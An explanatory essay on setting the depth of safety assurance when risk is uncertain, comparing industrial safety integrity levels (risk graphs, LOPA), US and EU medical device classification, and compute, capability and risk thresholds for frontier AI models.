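# Matching the depth of safety assurance to the stakes when the stakes are uncertain

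## What assurance is and why its depth depends on a guess

In safety engineering and regulation, assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe. Assurance always concerns a claim. In *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a joint ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary, a claim can include a property of the system, limits on that property's value, the tolerable uncertainty, and the period and conditions for which the claim holds. "This pump is safe" leaves out most of these parts. Someone could gather evidence for a more specific claim, such as "This pump will stop within two seconds of an overpressure signal, at any outdoor temperature, for ten years, with at most a one in a thousand chance of failing to do so."

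How much evidence people want depends on the system. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (2016) gives tongue depressors and implanted pacemakers as examples of medical devices under US law. The maker of a tongue depressor can normally sell it without sending a premarket notification to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. If the label does not call the product sterile, the maker is also exempt from most federal rules on manufacturing quality and must mainly keep records and complaint files, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Tongue depressor* entry. A pacemaker needs premarket approval, according to the FDA's *Product Classification* database. To get that approval, the maker must submit what the FDA calls valid scientific evidence, from human clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

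The tongue depressor and the pacemaker differ in their depth of assurance, which is how much evidence a regime requires from the maker, how rigorous that evidence must be and how independent its reviewers are. Most regimes set the depth by sorting systems into classes, which some industries call levels. The US has three classes for medical devices. The tongue depressor is in Class I, the lowest, and the pacemaker is in Class III, the highest.

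Regimes scale depth in this way because scrutiny is expensive. Between the tongue depressor's route and the pacemaker's lies a middle one, in which a maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. That comparison does not usually require clinical data, and the Congressional Research Service describes it as much cheaper and quicker than full approval. Time matters to patients as well as to makers, since a useful device helps nobody while it waits for review. By the FDA's figures, 47% of medical devices are Class I devices, 43% are Class II and 10% are Class III, so the heaviest demands fall on about a tenth of them. (The agency's own pages disagree about how many Class I devices escape premarket review. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives 74%, and a page for consumers gives 95%.)

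A single depth of assurance would be too little for some products and too much for others. If pacemakers got only as much assurance as tongue depressors, surgeons would be implanting pacemakers that had never been tested in a clinical study. Requiring the pacemaker's depth for tongue depressors would make companies run clinical trials of them, which would leave reviewers less time for pacemakers. According to ISO/IEC/IEEE, people want stronger grounds for confidence in a system the more they depend on it, especially when it is complex or novel. Novelty also makes the stakes hard to judge.

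### Sorting first, evidence second

Regimes that scale the depth of assurance to the stakes work in two steps. Someone classifies the system by the harm they expect it to cause, and the regime then requires evidence to match that classification.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, illustrates the steps. A basic guide from its publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC (2004)), uses the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Operators lift the cover to clean the blade, and an interlock has to stop the blade before it can injure them. A hazard analysis determines what the interlock must do. When the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment determines how certain that response must be. Risk combines the severity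 of the harm, here anything from a bruise to the loss of a hand, with its likelihood, which depends partly on whether operators lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. In the IEC's example, the interlock needs to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2. SILs grade the reliability of a safety function from 1, the lowest, to 4, and Analog Devices' *What are Safety Integrity Levels?* explains that each grade stands for roughly ten times more risk reduction than the one below. Higher grades require more rigorous engineering.

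Device regulation follows the same order. The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into classes, and a device's class determines which application its maker files. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, describe in advance the abilities that would worry them, test each model for those abilities and add safeguards to any model that has them.

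This order is circular. The second step produces the best evidence about how a system behaves and fails, but someone has to complete the first step before anyone knows how much of that evidence to gather. For industrial systems, the IEC requires engineers to determine all the safety requirements, including the SIL, before they design the safety system. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), guidance from a British industry body, accordingly places an independent check of the hazard assessment and the SIL before detailed design begins. The Association also cites a paper from the UK's safety regulator for the finding that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents. That figure covers every kind of specification error, including forgotten functions as well as wrong levels, so it is not a rate of misclassification, but it does indicate how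 much safety depends on decisions people make before there is anything to test.

Standards for AI contain the same tension. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that existing frameworks call for setting scope and objectives early in planning but also recommend revising continuously. Because frontier models keep changing after release, it is unclear when a developer knows enough to set objectives.

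A wrong guess can place a system in a lower class than its real risk warrants (under-classification) or in a higher one (over-classification). Under-classification is harder to detect. The maker of an over-classified device runs trials that a lower class would not have required, and the results may well show that the class was too high. The maker of an under-classified device skips the trials and never collects the data most likely to expose the mistake, so it has to be discovered from what happens to patients.

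### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty is about how often things happen. An engineer may know exactly which accident an interlock prevents but not how often operators will lift the cover or a relay will stick. Assessors commonly find such gaps. The 61508 Association lists the actual demand rate, meaning how often a safety function has to act, among the topics that designers have typically not fully understood. Counting past events helps reduce this uncertainty. US aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites this limit among several to show how they vary between industries. According to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers,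 regulators can set such limits because aviation has empirical data and well-understood failure modes.

Unknown uses are harder to deal with, because the classifier has to foresee what other people will do. The FDA bases a device's class on its intended use and the indications on its label. A scalpel is intended to cut tissue, for example, and its label can narrow that use by adding "for making incisions in the cornea". The uses of a general-purpose AI model are much less definite. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines but might also help terrorists develop new toxins. What a frontier model can do also depends on how users prompt it, which tools they connect to it and what other companies build on it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

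A model may also have dangerous capabilities that nobody has looked for yet, in which case whoever classifies the risk lacks a scenario as well as a frequency. The first published frameworks from AI companies concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, persuasion and autonomy, so a model with a dangerous ability outside those categories could pass every test under them. The Frontier Model Forum lists novel failure modes and the lack of historical data among the reasons AI risk is so difficult to estimate. Industrial assessors face a milder form of the problem. In The 61508 Association's experience, the most serious breaches of the standard tend to be in areas that a project has not addressed at all, and people who work beyond their experience are often unaware of what they do not know. An accident-free record offers little reassurance in such cases,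 because it is evidence only about behaviour that had a chance to occur during the period it covers.

### Three regimes compared

Industrial safety, medical devices and frontier AI divide the work of sorting differently. In industry, an interdisciplinary team of the system's stakeholders does the hazard and risk analysis, according to Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*. The highest safety integrity levels call for stricter methods and more independent reviewers. According to the software company itemis, IEC 61508 also highly recommends formal methods at those levels, meaning mathematical techniques for specifying a design and checking it against its specification.

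| Regime | What it sorts | Measure | Who sorts | What the top class demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial safety functions | Each safety function of a plant or machine | Severity of injury and frequency of exposure | An interdisciplinary project team | The strictest engineering methods and the most independent review |
| Medical devices (US) | Generic types of device | Intended use, and risk to the patient or user | The FDA | Approval before sale, on evidence from clinical trials |
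| Frontier AI models | Individual models | Computing power in EU law; capabilities in developers' own frameworks | EU lawmakers draw the line for computing power; developers judge capabilities | Stronger safeguards before development or release goes ahead; in the EU, also evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The entry for AI lists two measures because the field has not settled on one. A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer must do more. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold.

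A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Above it, the law treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, and the provider must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Compute is useful because a developer can forecast it before training starts, when there is no behaviour to test. But it is only an indirect indicator of harm. Better algorithms have made it possible to build risky systems with less compute than once thought necessary, so a small dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while evaluators may be overwhelmed by large models with only benign abilities. The Frontier Model Forum therefore regards compute as at best an initial filter, as do Koessler and colleagues.

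A capability threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger safeguards or deeper analysis once a model has it, such as giving clear instructions for synthesizing a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most developers use this kind of threshold, including Anthropic, whose policy matches particular capabilities to particular safeguards. Capability is more closely tied to harm than compute is, and it is easier to test than risk. But harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict. Ziosi and colleagues described much the same problem in 2026, and added that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when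 they aren't tied to a concrete scenario of harm.

Risk thresholds set the limit directly, as a likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The UK nuclear industry already has such limits. For each plant, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three, partly because the risks from a cyberattack and a biological weapon can be expressed in the same unit. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision.

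Their compromise is to work backwards from risk to capability. A company or regulator first sets the acceptable level of risk, then builds a risk model that traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm. It uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold and is the basis for day-to-day decisions. The procedure is valuable because it makes the reasoning behind a threshold visible, but it still depends on a guess, made one stage earlier. Someone has to estimate the severity and likelihood of harm to set the threshold, preferably before any model has crossed it.

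There are five competing views on how to choose a class under these conditions. One is to estimate the risk, in numbers or in categories, and set the level to match. Another is to classify a new product by its similarity to an older one with a known record. A third, more cautious view is to assume the higher class until someone shows that a lower one is enough. According to the FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification*, this is the formal starting point for devices new to the US market since 1976, whatever their risk. Advocates of safety cases would drop fixed levels and have each developer argue, with evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Others would start with a provisional class and correct it from experience.

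These views differ on whether anyone can measure a novel capability well enough to classify it, how the consequences of classifying a system too low compare with those of classifying it too high, and who should decide the class. The developer usually knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a low classification.

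## Estimating the risk and setting the level to match

To choose a class, process engineers estimate the risk, decide how much is tolerable, and set the level by the gap between the two. Their standard, IEC 61511, adapts IEC 61508 to the process industry, which includes oil, gas and chemical plants.

*Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) explains how to calculate the risk reduction a safety function must provide. A team estimates the risk from the process and its ordinary control system, identifies the tolerable risk, and divides the first by the second to get the required risk reduction. Relief valves, barriers and other protection supply part of that reduction, and the safety function has to supply the rest. If the risk without protection is 5,000 times the tolerable level, and a relief valve cuts it by a factor of 100, the safety function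 must cut it by a further factor of 50.

One argument for this view is that it directs effort to where it removes the most risk. Foord and colleagues report that only 19 of 300 functions on a fairly typical offshore gas platform needed a SIL, so the operator could concentrate its engineering and testing on those. Torres-Echeverria, in *On the Use of LOPA and Risk Graphs for SIL determination*, cites an estimate that one extra level can add tens of thousands of dollars to the cost of a function. At that rate, raising the other 281 functions by one level could cost millions. Foord and colleagues also treat a requirement as high as SIL 3 or SIL 4 as a reason to ask whether the plant relies too heavily on instruments and needs a redesign.

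The other argument is that people can check an explicit estimate. If a team writes down that a pump fails once in ten years and it fails three times in the next ten, anyone with the maintenance log can see the discrepancy and redo the calculation. A team that had only written "moderate risk" would have nothing to compare with the log. With numbers, the team can also compare a fire in one unit and a toxic leak in another on the same scale, and a regulator can dispute the written record line by line.

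### What the four levels mean

Some safety functions, such as a car's airbag, are needed less than about once a year. For these low-demand functions, each level corresponds to a range of the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the function fails when it is needed. Dividing 1 by the PFD gives the risk reduction factor.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Functions on the gas platform |
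|---|---|---|---|
| No SIL | 0.1 or more | 10 or less | 281 |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 18 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 0 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0 |

Operators still have a duty to maintain the functions in the top row, according to *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low/undefined safety integrity*, guidance for inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive.

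Functions that work often or continuously, such as a car's brakes, have a separate scale based on failures per hour. Foord and colleagues show how confusing the two scales can be. Suppose a function fails once in 50 years on average and guards against two hazards, one that arises every two weeks and one every ten years. It rates SIL 1 against the frequent hazard. But that hazard also tests the function every two weeks, so a failure stays hidden for only about a week. The PFD against the rare hazard is therefore about one week in 50 years, or 0.0004, which is SIL 3. The same equipment has two levels because a level depends on the hazard and the testing as well as the hardware.

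### The risk graph

A risk graph is a decision tree that branches on consequence, exposure, avoidability and demand rate. According to Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Extension to Chapter 2. SIL Allocation and Allocation Methods*, it first appeared in a German standard, and engineers initially used it for machinery. *A risk-based fuzzy arithmetic model to determine safety integrity levels* (Cheraghi, Reniers and colleagues, 2024) applies one to a vessel of flammable liquid, which can overflow and catch fire if the vessel's control system fails. The safety function is a trip that shuts a valve when the liquid level gets too high, and a separate system detects fires and douses them with water.

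The consequence is the number of people at risk multiplied by each person's chance of dying. Twenty operators usually attend the vessel, and each has a 0.5 chance of dying in a large release that is likely to ignite, so the expected toll is ten deaths. That puts the vessel in the highest of four categories, which covers anything above one death. Exposure, the share of time people are near the vessel, has only two values, with the cutoff at 10%. People are there half the time, so the higher value applies.

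Avoidability also has two values. A team can choose the lower one only if operators will learn that the safety system has failed, have a separate way to shut the process down or escape, and have more than an hour (or definitely enough time) to do so. Cheraghi and colleagues assume the vessel does not meet these conditions. The demand rate is how often the hazard would arise without the safety function. The control system fails about 0.1 times a year, in the middle of three ranges.

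This path through the graph ends at SIL 4. If the team gives credit for the fire system, which fails about one time in ten, the expected number of deaths drops from ten to one and the requirement drops to SIL 3. One death is the upper limit of its category, so adding a twenty-first operator would raise the requirement back to SIL 4.

Because each category in the graph is wide, the risk that remains after using it can vary greatly. Cheraghi and colleagues calculated that the tolerable risk implied by a typical graph ranges from 3.3 deaths per billion years, when every input is at the bottom of its range, to 3.3 deaths per 10,000 years, when every input is at the top, which is 100,000 times higher.

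### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) replaces most of these categories with multiplication. A team lists the events that could start an accident and estimates how often each occurs. It multiplies each frequency by the chance that every existing layer of protection fails, and often by the chance of conditions such as ignition. Then it adds the results and compares the total with the tolerable frequency. A layer counts only if it can prevent the accident, does not depend on the initiating event or on other layers, and can be audited.

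Lundteigen and Rausand use the example of a rotor that spins too fast and breaks its casing. The possible causes are a failed speed control, a sudden loss of load and a failed clutch. With the existing layers of protection in place, the three together would cause 0.0021 accidents a year. The tolerable frequency is 0.00001 a year, so a new safety function needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.005, which is in the range for safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

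For the flammable-liquid vessel, Cheraghi and colleagues multiply the control system's failure rate (0.1 a year) by the chance that the fire system fails (0.1), the chance of ignition (0.5), the chance that someone is present (0.5) and the chance that this person dies (0.5). The product is a 0.00125 chance of death per year. They treat a chance of 0.0001 per year as tolerable, so the trip has to reduce the risk by a factor of 12.5. This requires SIL 1, which is two or three levels below the risk graph's result.

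Cheraghi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the extra factors in LOPA and partly to different definitions of tolerable risk. Judging by their figures, the definitions seem to matter more. The LOPA calculation used a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for the risk to one person. The risk graph counted deaths among all twenty operators, and it implies a limit of 1 in a million if we take the middle of each range. Putting twenty people and the stricter limit into the LOPA calculation gives a required risk reduction factor of 25,000, which is SIL 4. The two methods can therefore give different levels from the same facts about the vessel, because the level also depends on a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

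A tolerable limit can apply to a whole plant or to one accident scenario, and Cheraghi and colleagues warn that teams often confuse the two. If 1 in 10,000 were the limit for a worker's total risk, and the worker faced ten scenarios like this one, each scenario could contribute only a tenth of that risk. The required risk reduction factor would rise from 12.5 to 125, and the trip would need SIL 2.

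### How errors in the estimates change the level

A simpler example shows how sensitive a level is to its inputs. An initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, and one other layer fails one time in ten, so the safety function has to act 0.01 times a year. The tolerable accident frequency is 0.00002 a year. Dividing the tolerable frequency by this demand rate gives a required PFD of 0.002, which is SIL 2. The table shows what happens if the engineers build the function to exactly that PFD and an estimate is wrong.

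| What is really true | Demands per year | Required PFD | Required level | Accident rate with a PFD of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimates are right | 0.01 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | At the tolerable limit |
| The layer fails twice as often | 0.02 | 0.001 | SIL 2, barely | 2 times the limit |
| The event is three times as frequent | 0.03 | 0.00067 | SIL 3 | 3 times the limit |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.00033 | SIL 3 | 6 times the limit |
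| The event also disables the layer | 0.1 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 | 10 times the limit |

Errors of a factor of two or three are small for this kind of work. Primatech's *The Impact of Risk Uncertainties on SIL Determination*, a consultancy's summary of an article by Paul Baybutt, warns that the best estimate of a failure rate can differ from the ends of its plausible range by a factor of ten or more, and that many practitioners ignore this.

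Accidents would not reveal the mistake for a very long time. At six times the tolerable rate, the plant would have one accident in about 8,000 years instead of one in 50,000. The initiating event is much more common, so it is more informative. The team expected one in ten years, and the operator will see about three. That is still weak evidence, since there would be an 8% chance of seeing at least three in ten years if the original estimate were right. Combining the logs of ten similar plants would leave little doubt that the estimate was too low.

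Under the standards, operators should make such checks. In *Where are your SIL assessments now?*, Fearnley, a consultant who leads these assessments, quotes guidance on IEC 61511 that a demand rate above the original assumption may require a change of SIL. Being able to correct an estimate helps only if someone goes back to it, and Fearnley knows of very few companies that routinely review their assessments. People change jobs, and the files go unused.

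A risk graph also loses information because it gives only the level, "SIL 2", and no target PFD. In this example, a designer who achieved a PFD of 0.009 would be within the SIL 2 band, but the plant would run at 4.5 times the tolerable rate even if every estimate were right. Fearnley therefore advises designers who work from a risk graph to aim for the strict end of the band.

### How the evidence grows with the level

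The most direct evidence for a PFD would be a long run of demands without a failure. If a function has a probability *p* of failing on each demand, and demands are independent, it survives *n* demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure probability is no higher than *p*, engineers need enough failure-free demands to bring (1 − *p*)ⁿ down to 5%. For small *p*, that takes about 3/*p* demands.

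Showing that a function is at least SIL 1 therefore takes about 30 failure-free demands, with 300 for SIL 2, 3,000 for SIL 3 (a PFD below 0.001) and 30,000 for SIL 4 (below 0.0001). A single failure during testing raises each figure by more than half. The test demands also have to resemble real ones, because 3,000 tests on a clean valve in a workshop prove little about a corroded valve in winter.

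Ordinary service produces too few demands to demonstrate the required reliability. The function in the worked example needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, which would take 1,500 demands to demonstrate, and it is expected to face one demand in a century. A thousand identical plants would need 150 years to accumulate that many.

Engineers get around this by calculating the PFD from the reliability of the parts. Foord and colleagues give a simple formula for regularly tested equipment, in which the PFD is roughly the interval between tests divided by twice the average time to failure. A function that fails once in 250 years on average and is tested every year has a PFD of 0.002. Valves and sensors are used at thousands of sites, so there may be plenty of data on them even when the plant is new. Testing more often lowers the PFD without any change to the hardware.

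The formula covers parts that wear out or break, but not mistakes in the design. A programmer's error is present from the start and will cause a failure every time the right conditions arise, however often technicians test the valve. Barnert, Kosmowski and Śliwiński (2012) therefore want an assessment to cover software faults, human error and failures that disable several parts at once, as well as random breakdowns. However, there are no tables of failure rates for newly written software.

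High levels therefore depend heavily on the stricter engineering methods and more independent review they require. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, notes that the rules for operation and maintenance typically become stricter too, and the standards restrict which hardware designs a team may use. These rules may plausibly prevent mistakes, but they do not measure the PFD. A SIL 4 claim depends partly on the belief that people who follow a demanding process make very few serious errors.

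All of this evidence concerns whether a function meets its assigned level. Barnert and colleagues treat the choice of level as a separate problem with its own uncertainties. In the worked example, engineers could prove that a function met SIL 2 when it needed SIL 3.

### What reviewers find in real assessments

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed for about 26 minutes before the vapour exploded. Regulators later asked operators of similar sites for layer of protection analysis (LOPA) studies of their tanks. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) describes what reviewers found in those studies.

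Some companies assumed that an operator would make a given mistake only once in 1,000 times and defended this as a middle value from a table in the standard. Experts at the Health and Safety Executive considered it a very low rate that needed strong evidence. If the other layer in the worked example were an operator who really fails one time in ten, a claim of one in 1,000 would raise the required PFD from 0.002 to 0.2, and the safety function would then need no SIL.

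Other companies took ignition probabilities from a report on offshore platform blowouts, which has little bearing on petrol vapour spreading around a tank. One engineer did not know where the company's error rates came from, only that it had always used them. None of the studies listed a human factors specialist among its participants, even though operators were part of many initiating events and some protection layers.

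Reviewers also found layers that were not independent. A company cannot count a tank gauge's high-level alarm as a layer when the initiating event is a failure of that gauge. Fearnley has seen early assessments that counted an alarm, the operator's response to it and an automatic action as three layers, although all three relied on one instrument. If each is assumed to fail one time in ten, the team has claimed a 1,000-fold risk reduction where only a tenfold one is justified, and has set the level two grades too low.

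A subtler mistake is to lower the risk estimate twice, once because operators spend little time near a tank and again because they will respond to an alarm. The response often begins with an operator walking to the tank to see what is wrong, so they are in the danger zone just when the accident happens.

Most of these errors make the required level too low, but risk graphs seem more often to make it too high. Torres-Echeverria reviewed the literature comparing the two methods and found several specialists who consider the graphs conservative. Clive De Salis, author of a user guide to them, expects the graph in IEC 61508 to give higher levels than necessary in most cases. One cause, according to Fearnley, is that the lowest value for exposure is usually 10% of the time, while the chance that someone is close to the point where a long pipeline breaks may be only 1%. The graph then overstates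 the risk tenfold, which raises the required level by one.

This evidence consists of expert opinion, case studies and regulators' reviews, none of which compares assigned levels with later accident rates. Torres-Echeverria cautions that analysts have to verify the assumption that a risk graph is conservative. Safety regulators give less attention to LOPA's pessimistic results than to its optimistic ones, so the Buncefield reviews may also exaggerate the difference. There is still reason to expect LOPA to be optimistic, because each added layer or condition can only lower the estimated risk. Primatech adds that because qualifying a safety system takes work, analysts may be tempted to pick figures from the low end of a range so that they do not need one.

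### Proposed repairs

Calibration is the most established way to correct risk graphs. The graphs printed in the standards are examples, and a company has to adapt them to its own limits. In Lundteigen and Rausand's method, the company divides the tolerable accident frequency for each path by the product of the values for exposure, avoidability and demand rate. This gives the required probability of failure on demand (PFD). In their example, the worst consequence is tolerable once in a million years, people are always present and cannot escape, and the hazard arises once in ten years, so the required PFD is 0.00001. They mark this as more than a single safety function can provide, whereas the uncalibrated graph gives SIL 4.

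Calibration removes much of the disagreement between methods. When Fearnley checked clients' graphs, those with the same underlying limits as LOPA gave essentially the same levels. De Salis also believes a well-designed graph can match LOPA. Torres-Echeverria points out that the extra design and record-keeping may use up the time a graph was meant to save.

Many companies therefore use both. The team quickly screens hundreds of functions with a graph, then analyses the important ones in more detail. Gabriel proposes a version in which any function rated above SIL 2 goes on to a second, more quantitative assessment. This is efficient if the screening errs on the high side. A function rated too low in the first round may never reach the second.

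Fuzzy methods try to represent uncertainty in the inputs. For example, if an expert describes a failure rate as "low", the method converts the word into a range of rates, treating those in the middle as fully plausible and those towards the edges as less so. In *An alternative approach to safety integrity level determination*, Ouazraoui and Nait-Said (2019) applied a fuzzy risk graph to two accident scenarios and concluded that continuous scales give more precise levels. However, a precise level such as 2.3 can still be inaccurate if the inputs are poor.

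Cheraghi and colleagues developed a fuzzy version of LOPA and tried it on their vessel. They consulted five people at a petrochemical facility and weighted each person's opinion by job title, education, age and length of service. Three rated the control system's failure rate as low, roughly 0.03 to 0.3 a year. The other two chose the next category, ten times higher. The chief executive chose the tolerable risk, also in words.

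The method gave SIL 1 for the risk to an individual and SIL 2 for the risk to the group, so the vessel got SIL 2. But the required reduction in individual risk ranges from about 0.0001, which means the vessel is already far safer than it needs to be, to about 57,000, which is SIL 4. Even the values that the method treats as fully plausible range from no SIL to SIL 2. The method chooses the lowest level for which the area under the curve representing enough protection is larger than the area representing too little, so there can still be a considerable chance that the chosen level is too low.

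Cheraghi and colleagues expect their method to give more accurate results than conventional ones because it accounts for uncertainty. The case study cannot show this, because nobody knows the vessel's true accident rate. It does show the experts' disagreement, which a single figure would have hidden.

Engineers can also use ordinary probability to carry uncertainty through the calculation. Suppose the team in the worked example is 95% confident that its event frequency is right to within a factor of three and its layer's failure rate to within a factor of two. Suppose also that the errors are independent and log-normally distributed, so that an estimate is as likely to be half the true value as double it. A PFD of 0.002 then has only an even chance of keeping the plant within its limit, and there is about a 15% chance that the function needs SIL 3. To be 95% confident of meeting the limit,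 the engineers have to aim for a PFD of about 0.0007, which is SIL 3. Where teams have data to support such ranges, this method is clearly worthwhile, because it lets them choose their level of confidence instead of accepting an even chance of meeting the limit.

### Estimating without a failure history

The same calculation is less helpful when there is no record of failures. If the team thinks each estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, the required PFD for 95% confidence falls to about 0.00013, near the bottom of the SIL 3 range. A factor of thirty makes it 0.000035, which is SIL 4. The team's best estimates have not changed, so the level now depends on how unsure the team says it is, and it has no data to support that judgment either.

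Wider ranges also don't account for causes the team has overlooked. Barnert and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about the values in a model from uncertainty about whether the model is right and whether it is complete. In the rotor example, loss of load accounts for nearly half the expected accidents. A team that forgot this cause could put generous margins around the other two and still leave it out. Calibration has the same limitation, because a company can calibrate a graph only for hazards it has thought of.

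For familiar equipment, Norway's offshore industry has an alternative to risk graphs, layers of protection analysis (LOPA) and similar methods. Lundteigen and Rausand describe an industry guideline that sets minimum safety integrity levels (SILs) for standard safety functions, calculated from field data. Engineers look up the function in a table and use the level given. If the function isn't listed, they go back to the other methods, so the functions with the least history depend most on judgement.

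Engineers can usually estimate the risk of a new industrial system because it consists largely of old parts. An engineer who designs an unusual shutdown system can still find failure rates for its valves and sensors. Developers of frontier AI models have no such rates for the components of a model's ability to help someone make a weapon. People who want to misuse a model will also look for the safeguard most likely to fail, so multiplying average failure rates can badly understate the risk. These problems support Koessler and colleagues' reluctance to base a release decision on risk estimates alone. The estimates can still show which assumption matters most and how much experts disagree about it.

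## Placing a new product by its likeness to older ones

A new product usually resembles an older one. A regulator can find the most similar older product and demand the same depth of assurance, instead of estimating the new product's risk from scratch. Norway's offshore engineers do something similar when they look up a standard safety function in a table, and most of the US system for medical devices depends on such comparisons.

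A long record of use includes failures that nobody predicted, which a fresh estimate would leave out. If surgeons have already put a similar hip implant into 50,000 people, the failures among those patients come from every cause, foreseen or not. The record may also cover ten or twenty years, much longer than companies normally run trials before selling a product.

Comparison also makes small improvements easier. Suppose a company finds a stronger glue for the tip of a catheter. If that change restarted the whole review, the company might keep selling the weaker catheter. Reviewers would also have far more work. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* that the FDA let an average of 2,825 devices a year onto the market by comparison with an older device and approved 31 a year after full review. Sending all of them through full review would multiply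 the number of full reviews by about 90.

### Device classes and routes in the United States

Class III devices usually need premarket approval, as pacemakers do. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs and infusion pumps, usually go through 510(k) clearance, a cheaper middle route named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

The older device, called the predicate, must already be legally on the US market. To count as substantially equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technological characteristics, or the maker must show that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers often rely on laboratory tests and a description of the device.

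A finding of substantial equivalence also gives the new device a classification, as the FDA told DePuy Orthopaedics in a letter filed with the company's *510(k) Summary* (2005). A device without a suitable predicate stays in Class III, the default, unless its maker obtains a lower class through the De Novo process.

Some Class III devices have also reached the market by 510(k) clearance. When Congress created the classes in 1976, it let makers of existing Class III types use this route until the FDA either lowered the class or required premarket approval. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, counted 19 types on which the FDA had still not decided in December 2012, 22 years after Congress had told it to set a timetable. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of US and European rules, cites a government audit showing that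 from 2003 to 2007 the FDA cleared 228 submissions for Class III devices through 510(k) and granted only about 170 original premarket approvals.

### Classes by rule in the European Union

The EU instead classifies devices by rule. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation has 22 rules that assign devices to one of four classes (I, IIa, IIb or III), based on factors such as what a device is for and how long it stays in the body. Rule 11 covers software.

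| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment | IIa |
| Informs decisions that could lead to surgery or a serious decline in health | IIb |
| Informs decisions that could lead to death or an irreversible decline in health | III |
| Monitors bodily processes | IIa |
| Monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger | IIb |
| Anything else | I |

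A program that reads brain scans to guide stroke treatment belongs in Class III under the EU's rule, because a wrong reading can kill the patient. The number of similar programs already on sale doesn't affect its class. In the US, the maker would first look for a similar older device to use as a predicate. The EU's method keeps the class tied to the possible harm because each new product is classified directly from the rule.

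But a rule can be wrong for a whole category. Cohen's *Out of joint* (2011) describes a metal hip implant that went on sale in Europe in 2003. The rules then put it in Class IIb, so its maker did not have to test it in patients. Even when a rule sets the class, a maker may still use comparison with an older product as evidence. Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce (2014) report in *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* that the same implant reached European hospitals through a clause that let companies rely on similarity to a product already on sale.

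### How small differences add up

A device can closely resemble its predicate, and the predicate can closely resemble its own, but after ten such steps the newest device may have little in common with the first. Suppose laboratory tests cannot distinguish a device from one that fails 10% more often. Each new version could then fail 10% more often than the last and still pass as equivalent. After ten versions, the failure rate would be 2.6 times the original, but reviewers who compared each version only with the one before it would never have seen a large difference. This is a worst case, because companies usually intend their changes as improvements.

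A maker can also cite several predicates for different parts of a device. Each part may then have a precedent even though nobody has used the parts together.

The first device in the chain may also be untested. Many early predicates were on sale before 1976, when makers did not have to prove that their devices were safe and effective. As Ardaugh and colleagues explain, clearance means only that the FDA considers a device at least as safe and effective as its predicate. If no device in the chain was tested in patients, the newest one has no clinical evidence behind it.

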